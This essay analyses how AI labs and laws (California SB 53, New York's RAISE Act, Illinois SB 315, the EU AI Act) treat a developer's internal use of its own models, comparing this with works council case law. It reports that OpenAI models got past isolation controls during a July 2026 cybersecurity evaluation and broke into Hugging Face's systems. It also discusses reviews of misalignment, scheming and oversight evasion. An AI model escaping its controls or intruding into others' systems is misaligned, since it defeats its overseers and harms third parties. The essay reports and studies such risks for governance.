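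OpenAI then watches how the model behaves in real work and uses what it learns to decide on release. Employers defend pilots on the same grounds, but OpenAI treats the trial as a deployment and reviews the model before the trial starts and again before release.

The later review is more demanding. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI carries out more safety evaluations before release, publishes the results in a system card and has outside parties test its most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised while staff were using the model. Outside testing therefore happens at the release stage, so employees may work with a model for weeks before anyone independent of the company examines it.

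It is less clear who can stop a model from moving to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In works council terms, this is consultation rather than consent, with no equivalent of the German conciliation committee.

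### Work that happens inside the sandbox

OpenAI also uses its models a good deal during the research stage. It says it controls research strictly partly because it sometimes runs models there in much larger groups than in public products. It gives the example of the 10,000 agents it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under the French test of use, a company would struggle to call that a mere experiment, because the result was valuable in itself. OpenAI classes it as research because the agents worked inside the sandbox.

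For a safety review, OpenAI's approach makes more sense than the French one up to a point. A model that solves a problem in isolation can do less damage than one that has access to the whole network, even if the second is only tidying up a spreadsheet. But the isolated model's results may still leave the sandbox. A mathematical proof can do little harm, but code that goes straight into the company's training software might be harmful. A boundary based on the model's access should therefore also cover any results the lab takes out and uses, much as the Workday agreement allowed test reports but banned their use in personnel decisions.

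Isolation can also fail before any employee has started ordinary work with a model. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review before staff use would have come too late to prevent this. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it would never have had a pre-release review. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI responded by tightening its requirements for training and testing as well as for release.

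OpenAI has since proposed starting safety documentation much earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them, so for now the proposal is guidance rather than a fixed review.

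The company can at least end the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system that works even if the researchers built no stop function into their own programs. This makes research reversible in the weakest sense found in the works council cases, since it stops the model without undoing anything the model has already done.

### Two meanings of "deployed" at OpenAI

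OpenAI's other safety documents set duties that depend on whether a model is "deployed", but they don't explain whether that includes staff use. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so the definition of deployment matters less for it. For a High model, the definition determines whether engineers can work with the model before the safeguards are ready. The framework also provides for testing capabilities "before we deploy our models and during development". That wording gives reason to expect some results before staff use, but it sets no deadline for them.

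OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". It covers internal deployment only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and it defines neither kind of deployment. It also allows OpenAI to approve a model with acceptable risks for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)" and, separately, to deploy it. That passage treats internal use as separate from deployment, whereas the November document treats it as a form of deployment.

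The difference matters because the governance framework requires evaluations "before deployment". If staff use doesn't count as deployment, OpenAI could let engineers work with a model first and evaluate it afterwards without breaking this rule. The company now reviews models before staff use them, so it probably does not read the framework that way. But an outsider who wanted to hold OpenAI to this practice would have to rely on the November document, which describes it, because the framework written for regulators may not require it.

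The governance framework does better on changes to a model OpenAI has already assessed. For models that fall under EU law, the company promises to update its safety report if it has reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. Its examples are a material change in the model's abilities through further training, a serious incident, and new uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. This covers both situations that caused trouble in the French upgrade cases, a stronger model behind the same interface and heavier reliance on the same model. But OpenAI promises only to update the report, not to seek permission, so it can use the model in the new way before the update is finished.

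OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception avoids work on a model about to become obsolete, but it would be less reasonable if OpenAI kept using the old model internally after the new one came out, or kept delaying the release.

In August 2026, OpenAI described its original framework, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on 1 September and named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. So OpenAI had not placed the model from the July incident at that level, although that model had already broken into another company's systems.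 A duty that starts with a finding of Critical capability would not have applied to it.

### Anthropic's review before internal deployment

Anthropic also treats staff use as a deployment that needs its own review. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a section headed "Pre-internal-deployment review process". The report uses both "internal deployments" and "internal usage" for what follows the review. An outsider can't tell from either phrase alone whether giving five researchers access counts as deployment, or whether the whole engineering staff must have it.

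The review can be short; for Mythos Preview it took 24 hours. A day is probably enough to run prepared tests and have a few people read the results, but it would not be enough for an outside expert to form an opinion, for which French law allows two months. Anthropic relies heavily on controls that continue after access begins: automated systems that check records of the model's activity, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes and classifiers that can block an action before it happens.

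NS Reizigers used the same defence successfully in the Netherlands, but it works only for damage that the organisation can absorb. The Anthropic report reflects this limit by assessing reversible and irreversible threats from internal usage separately. It concludes that the company's safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from most of the threats it considers in each category.

The report also rates catastrophic harm from external usage as unlikely compared with harm from internal usage, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers there. The difference in access makes this understandable. A customer may use a model to write marketing copy, while the lab's own agents work on its code, safeguards and next model. If that assessment is right, a lab that saves its most thorough review for release is giving less scrutiny to internal use, which is the more dangerous step.

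A review process also has to cover every model and agent the lab is running. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report by the blogger thezvi, lists among its subjects a case of agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. We can't tell from one case how often the controls fail, but it means that a review of a model's planned safeguards is only as reliable as the lab's knowledge of where the model is running.

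### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic added an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed legislation with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

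Anthropic's 14-day wait does not depend on a test result or anyone's approval, so the research can begin after two weeks whatever the company has or hasn't found. The one-month pause in Dutch law is more useful because the works council can go to court in that time. Anthropic's wait would have more effect if someone were responsible for examining the model during it and had the power to extend it.

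The rule also lets staff use the model from the start for other work, such as fixing bugs in products, testing security or studying the model's safety. The boundary therefore depends on the purpose of the work, as it did at CS Group, but purposes are harder to separate in a lab. An engineer who uses the model to speed up the software that trains all the company's models is improving future capabilities, though the task may look like routine maintenance. Safety research can also produce methods that make models more useful, and vice versa.

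Another gap is that the 14 days run from the end of training, but a lab can use a checkpoint before then. Read literally, the promise would not stop Anthropic from using an early checkpoint for capabilities research and then pausing for two weeks once the final version was ready. That would defeat the purpose, and Anthropic presumably doesn't intend it. A rule for several companies would need to cover the first capable checkpoint as well as the finished model. It would also need some measure of which models "advance the frontier", since the developer has the best information on that and an interest in the answer.

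The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the promised 14-day wait is far too short. If self-improving AI needed six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude to reach dangerous levels, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add only twelve weeks in total. The promise is indeed a very weak way to slow AI development. It may be worth more as a precedent, because a lab has accepted that using a model for its own research is a separate step with its own starting date, even when employees already use that model for other work.

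The steps and the labs' rules for them look roughly like this:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | Isolation and monitoring; safety documentation proposed before continuing some training runs | Sandboxes and monitoring |
| Wider staff access | Safety review, with tests of alignment and ease of monitoring | "Pre-internal-deployment" review; 24 hours for Mythos Preview |
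| Research on more capable models | Part of internal deployment once outside the sandbox | 14-day wait after training, as an experiment |
| Release | Further safety review; outside testing of the most capable models | System card; first release of Mythos Preview only to a few partners |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the 2025 survey

Google DeepMind uses the size of an internal deployment to help decide whether it needs a safety review. In September 2025, it announced that it would extend the safety reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that had reached its thresholds for automating AI research. Until then, those reviews had applied to external launches. Google DeepMind didn't say how many users would make a deployment "large-scale", which raised the same question the Nanterre judge faced with MetLife about how many people can use a system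 before a trial becomes a deployment. Because the review also depends on a capability threshold, a weaker model could be deployed to the whole staff without being reviewed.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, tied access to the level of risk. It limited access to a "high" risk model to a core research team. For a "critical" risk model, it limited access to a small number of experts while Meta stopped development. This restricts staff use more directly than a review does, because extending access from the team to a whole department would break the limit. But the limit applies only once Meta has assessed the model and found the risk, so the framework again leaves open how many people may use the model before then.

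Companies' practice in late 2025 varied a great deal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, included an indicator on internal deployments in its November 2025 assessment of AI companies. The survey had columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta. It asked whether outside safety evaluations had taken place before or after "broad internal deployment". One company answered that they had come before, and another that they had come after. A third had finished its outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence beforehand. (Situational awareness means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and scheming means that it covertly pursues aims of its own.)

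The survey's next question was how much safety testing the company required for broad internal deployment. The possible answers ranged from "no formal risk management requirements" to the same effort for internal as for external deployment. OpenAI chose neither of these and replied that models at the Critical level, or on course to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". It said it had no such model yet. The answer described no requirement for models below that level, which at the time included every model OpenAI had.

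The companies also answered a question about safeguards. One restricted "helpful-only" models to staff with a research need, for a limited time, and kept records of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Another had the same restriction and added protections against misuse while the model was running. A third wrote that its "nuanced rigorous approach" depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. OpenAI referred to its answer about Critical models. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all staff use of its frontier models and had adopted a review before that use began, so the survey is no longer a good guide to its rules.

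The Future of Life Institute's survey also left room for interpretation by asking about "broad" deployment. A company with several thousand employees could have given a model to several hundred engineers and still truthfully answered that it had tested the model before broad deployment. The answers would have been easier to compare if the survey had followed the French judges, who usually count the staff concerned rather than the whole workforce.

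### Outside reviews of internal use

The survey recorded what companies chose to report about themselves. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes further and describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose a period, 16 February to 16 March, and looked at the agents in use during it, so the assessment did not depend on a release or on what any company called a deployment. The period happened to include the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, well before the public heard of the model.

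In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

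The criticism concerns a central part of Anthropic's argument. In its report, Anthropic claims that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did. If the evidence for the first claim is weak, as Jurkovic and colleagues think, the second offers only modest reassurance. The remaining claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have kept hidden.

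A review that finds a model safe chiefly because it is not very capable cannot cover a much more capable successor, although the works council's opinion on the first version of Raiponse could still cover the second. Anthropic had earlier argued that its finding of a very low but not negligible risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This approach can save unnecessary work on small updates, provided the scope excludes substantially more capable models.

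For the October review, which was relatively brief, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts of the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, a lab that can suppress an unfavourable review has more power over its reviewers than a French employer has over the CSE, which can give a negative opinion without the employer's consent.

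METR had better access for its next review, on the risk that AI takes over research and development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. Amodei reports that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see the announcements and instructions that show what a lab plans to do with a model, as the CSE members at CS Group did when management presented its software.

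Both reviews came after staff had begun using the models. The November review covered the models of 15 July, so METR's conclusions appeared almost four months later, when engineers may already have moved on to a newer model. An outside review of this kind can check whether the lab's own review was sound and improve the next one. Unless the evaluators start much earlier, though, it cannot serve as the review that must finish before staff use begins.

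METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed this threshold since its previous risk report, which may have been an improvement but also shows that a developer can change the threshold it has to monitor. A company and a well-informed outsider could therefore disagree, months later, about whether a model had been capable enough to trigger a warning. The date the lab gave its engineers access to the model would have been much easier to establish.

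## How AI laws treat a developer's use of its own models

Anthropic had set its own warning threshold and so could change it. A lab cannot change a boundary set by statute, and California, New York and the EU have all legislated on when a developer's duties begin. EU law comes closest to starting those duties on the date staff get access, though how far it covers a lab's own use of its models is disputed.

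### "Deploy" in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the Act can apply before anyone has used the model.

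For most purposes, the boundary depends on the word "deploy". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI laws, defines it as making a model "available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A lab's own staff are not third parties, so they could all work with a model for a year without the lab deploying it.

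This definition determines when the public learns about a model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it released the model to a few partners, not in February, when its staff started using it.

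The definition is easier to apply than anything in the French orders because it depends only on who has access and why, but some cases are still unclear. The Act defines "affiliate" but does not settle whether a sister company is a third party, which matters to a lab such as Google DeepMind that belongs to a large group. If a partner spends a month evaluating a model and also uses it for ordinary work, the lab and a regulator could disagree about the main purpose, as MetLife and its works council did about the pilot.

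### "Extensively"

SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover the developer's approach to ten subjects, including reviewing its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision" to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally".

The Act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that it gives no guidance on whether the word refers to how long or how much people use the model, how closely the developer has connected it to other systems, or how much people rely on its output. For example, five researchers might let a model work around the clock on the software that will train its successor, while 3,000 of their colleagues each ask it one question a week. The colleagues' use is extensive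 if the measure is the number of users, but the researchers' use is extensive if the measure is hours of work or the possible consequences. A lab could choose either measure in good faith. The labour cases suggest some ways to make the word more precise.

The provision has no exception for research. OpenAI classed its work on the Navier–Stokes problem as research, but it was extensive internal use in the ordinary sense of the term.

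Because the Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, a lab can define "extensively" itself. It could write, for example, that it will review a model before more than 200 employees have access, or before the model can change production code. The lab would then have to comply with that rule, and the Act forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A vague word in the statute therefore does less harm than it would in a direct ban, provided the lab's framework is more precise. If the framework only repeats "extensively", an outsider has nothing definite to enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the question open, because it defines neither internal nor external deployment.

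The words "as part of the decision" place the review before extensive use begins, though not before first use. This resembles the Dutch requirement that advice come while it can still affect the decision. But the review then depends on someone deciding to use the model extensively. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may move from experiments to everyday reliance without a single moment that is clearly "deployment". A lab that gives a model to 50 engineers, then to 200, then to everyone who asks, may never hold a meeting on whether to use it extensively. Under the French rule on staged decisions, each expansion could need its own consultation, but SB 53 has no such rule.

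SB 53 also requires a review but not a favourable result. A lab that found its safeguards inadequate and went ahead would break this part of the Act only if it had promised in its framework to stop. A French employer can also go ahead after a negative opinion, but it must first get that opinion from its works council rather than form it itself.

### Internal use without a minimum

Two other provisions of SB 53 apply to internal use, however limited. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of the developer's choosing.

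These summaries are useful because they do not depend on a release. A model that a lab keeps in-house permanently should appear in them if the lab has assessed its risks. But a summary may come only after a short period of internal use has ended. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, long enough for a three-monthly schedule to produce about two summaries. For Mythos Preview, the corresponding period was six weeks, so a lab on the same schedule could give staff a model and announce it publicly between one summary and the next.

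The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They contain the developer's conclusions without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for independently verifying the summaries. The office therefore learns less than METR did from Anthropic's internal report.

All these duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that fills a lab's software with ordinary security holes would probably not pose a catastrophic risk unless those holes could lead to such an incident.

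A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and California's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. This category is also narrow. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, presumably without causing death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. A break-in like that would count only if the models had deceived their developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise, California might receive no incident report about a break-in by an unreleased model.

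### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing its main text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53. It also requires a framework that covers the review of assessments and safeguards before a developer decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and it doesn't define that word either. The differences are in how much control the state has over the details:

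- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach.
- A developer that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In California, it only has to inform the state in writing.
- The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
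- The new office can adopt rules to implement the Act.

The power to make rules may be the most useful of these, because the office could probably use it to explain what "extensively" means without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

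New York also has a registration duty with much broader wording. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. "Operate" appears to cover any internal use, from the first day. However, the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the models its staff are using. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

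That unit will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, which gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a lab promises to review every model before 200 people use it, an investigator can use access records to prove that the lab broke the promise, but a promise to review before "extensive" use leaves room for argument.

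Illinois has passed a third state law, SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its trigger as "significant internal use", which is no easier to measure than "extensively". Cooley gives the effective date as 1 January 2028, but Skadden's note *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027. The law also requires confidential risk assessments every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

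Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. If auditors have to check whether a developer followed its framework, they will need to decide when internal use became significant. That could produce a working definition of "significant" sooner than litigation would, though each auditor might choose a different one.

### First use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the market, or that put AI systems into service. It does not use "deploy" as its boundary. An AI system is roughly a model plus the interface, tools and other components that make it usable.

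Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to its first user or "for own use in the Union". The words "own use" are the main reason to think that the Act covers internal use. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, infers from other EU product laws that to "supply" a system is to make it available. On that reading, a lab that builds a coding agent for its own engineers puts the agent into service by making it available to them.

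On this reading, deployment begins very early. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, places its start at the end user's first use of the system in the EU for its intended purpose. The use need not be extensive, so one engineer's first working day with the agent might be enough. The French test of use is more lenient, since the Nanterre judge relied on several months of use by all the staff concerned.

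The Act also applies to "deployers" established or located in the EU, which it defines as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal use. A lab with a European office could therefore be both the provider and the deployer of the same system.

If only staff in San Francisco use a system, it is hard to call that "own use in the Union", so a lab might avoid these rules by keeping a new model away from its European staff until release. Article 2(1)(c) closes part of this gap by covering providers and deployers based outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab whose internal system produces research results that the lab's European employees then use. To avoid coverage, the lab would have to keep the model's output, as well as the model, out of its European office, which may be impractical for a company whose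 engineers share one code base.

### The exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if the provider built it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". A lab might argue that improving AI is scientific research, so everything it does before release falls outside the Act.

Pistillo thinks this exclusion is much narrower, and the wording supports that view. A general-purpose model that staff use for coding, data work and research has several purposes. Under Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory explanation, any other AI system that people may use for research remains subject to the Act. The recital treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the provider puts the resulting system into service or on the market.

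The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production, even in a pilot plant. By analogy, a lab is doing scientific research when it trains a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw responds to safety training, and product-oriented research when it uses a model to make its chips run more efficiently.

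The chemicals analogy helps with judging purpose but works poorly for scale, because some pure science is enormous. Pistillo acknowledges this with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection rules also describe scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Purpose can be hard to judge too, because a discovery about how models learn may begin as basic science and become part of a commercial training run six months later.

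Labs could also cite Recital 109, which refers to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. This wording suggests that a scientific use might be enough for the exemption, even if the model has other purposes. Pistillo replies that a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(6) requires that the model be both developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

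OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would be a hard case. Its purpose was plainly scientific, but if the underlying model was a general one, OpenAI had not developed that model specifically for science. OpenAI might still argue that it built the surrounding system, with its thousands of cooperating agents, only for mathematics. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether a specially built system qualifies if it contains a general model.

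### Testing before service

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion is the closest equivalent to an employer's claim that it is only running a pilot. If internal use counts as putting into service, the exclusion ends when that use begins; otherwise, it could last until release.

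Pistillo takes the first view, that the article covers the time before any deployment, internal or external. This is the more natural reading for systems, since Article 3(11) expressly includes own use. But this reading does not settle when own use starts. Engineers who try an unfinished coding agent on real faults, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, are both testing it and using it for its intended purpose.

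The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which further weakens the pilot defence. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This testing does not count as putting the system into service if it satisfies the Act's conditions.

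A lab that gives engineers a system for a month of ordinary work has therefore put the system into service if the work counts as own use. If the work counts as a real-world test instead, the exclusion for testing does not apply.

The practical effect may be small, however, because the Act's detailed conditions for real-world testing concern high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, and an internal coding agent would usually not be one. A frontier lab's most important duties come from the Act's rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which have a different boundary.

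### General-purpose models and Recital 97

For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions placing on the market but not putting into service. This is the strongest textual objection to the view that the Act covers internal use. Article 3(63) supports the objection because its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

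One of Pistillo's two answers is that "placing on the market" can include internal use, because the definition covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

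The better answer relies on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Labs can do little with a bare model. To write and run code, the model needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system. Once staff start using that system, the model would count as placed on the market, and the lab would owe the duties that follow.

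But under the same recital, the obligations for models should not apply if the provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential" to what it offers third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not discuss it at length. It deserves more attention because a lab that loses the argument about putting into service will rely on it next.

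In the first weeks of a trial, a lab may well be right to say that a new model is merely convenient for its engineers, who managed without it a month earlier. This argument weakens once the lab cannot keep to its schedules without the model. A model that writes much of the code in the lab's products, or monitors their safety, looks essential to a service for third parties. This is less clear for a model that only helps to design a successor, because the product that depends on it does not exist yet.

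The other condition concerns people's rights. A model that ranks job applicants or reads customers' conversations could affect those rights, even if its output never leaves the company. It is less clear that a model affects anyone's rights by creating a small chance of a catastrophe. The recital seems written for ordinary business software, and it fits badly with a model whose main danger is its ability to break into computer systems.

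The exception also supports part of Pistillo's case, because exempting some purely internal processes would be unnecessary if internal use never triggered the obligations. The most plausible reading is that the Act covers a general-purpose model once the lab uses it internally for something essential to its business, though it is unclear whether the first weeks of use count. However, a recital can only help interpret the articles, and Pistillo himself treats the whole question as open.

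Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal models, it would oddly apply to an internal system built on a narrow, weak model but not to one built on the lab's most capable model. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose but a less decisive one about its wording, since lawmakers may have deliberately chosen lighter rules for general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice requires

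The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce the risks of models with systemic risk throughout each model's life, including before it goes on the market.

If a lab intends to sell a model, the weeks of staff use before release are part of that model's lifecycle, whether or not they count as putting it into service. The dispute over internal use therefore matters most for a model that the lab never means to release, such as the main one involved in OpenAI's July incident.

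Measure 4.2 comes close to a review before internal use. A signatory may proceed with developing a model, offering it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which includes a lab's own use. A finding of unacceptable risk therefore blocks internal use, whereas SB 53 attaches no consequence to the assessment.

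However, Measure 4.1 lets the signatory decide what is acceptable by defining its own risk tiers and criteria. Kwon and Casper warn that a lab could describe its offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic's August risk report rates catastrophic harm as more likely from internal use than from external use.

The Code also requires a detailed Model Report, which must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also outline how the signatory plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator would learn a good deal from such a report about what the lab does with its own model. An appendix to the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

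But signatories owe the report only when they place a model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that, for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, along with reports of any serious incidents. They could therefore learn how a lab plans to manage risk, but not which models its engineers use or how capable those models are.

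Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, rather than on a fixed schedule. This can happen, for example, because the model has access to more tools or uses more computing power to answer. The measure would cover a stronger model behind the same interface, which the French ruling on Raiponse might not cover. The provider still judges which changes are material, and Kwon and Casper point out that many small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is material on its own.

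### Proposals in the US Congress

Earlier federal proposals treated deployment as beginning at release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". According to Kwon and Casper, the bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even for internal systems, but its ban on deploying without complying would never apply to a model that stayed in-house.

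In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to provide for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Two of the three main bills now before Congress still concentrate on external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement resembles a works council's right of consent, but the government would hold the right and exercise it after the period of internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

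The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". It is the only one of these proposals that would have an outsider examine a model before the lab's own staff start using it in earnest. Hashim and colleagues do not report how the draft defines internal deployment. If the draft does not define the term, a lab could give a model to several hundred engineers and call that development, although the evaluators could at least see how the engineers were using it.

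The draft would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model and issue emergency orders to halt. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate power to refuse ordinary internal use after a bad test result. The draft may therefore give the government something like a right to be heard before internal deployment and a right of consent before release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

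### The boundary words compared

The table uses Cooley's wording for Illinois and that of Hashim and colleagues for the MONITOR and SAFE bills.

| Text | Boundary words | Defined? | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "Deploy" | Yes: available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | Transparency report, before or at the same time |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "Use it extensively internally" | No | Review of risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision, under the developer's own framework |
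| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "Internal use" | No, but no minimum either | Confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act | "Develop, deploy, or operate" | Only "deploy" | Disclosure statement identifying the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Significant internal use" | Cooley gives no definition | Review of risk assessments and safeguards beforehand |
| EU AI Act, systems | "Putting into service" | Yes: includes first supply for own use in the EU | Duties that depend on the type of system |
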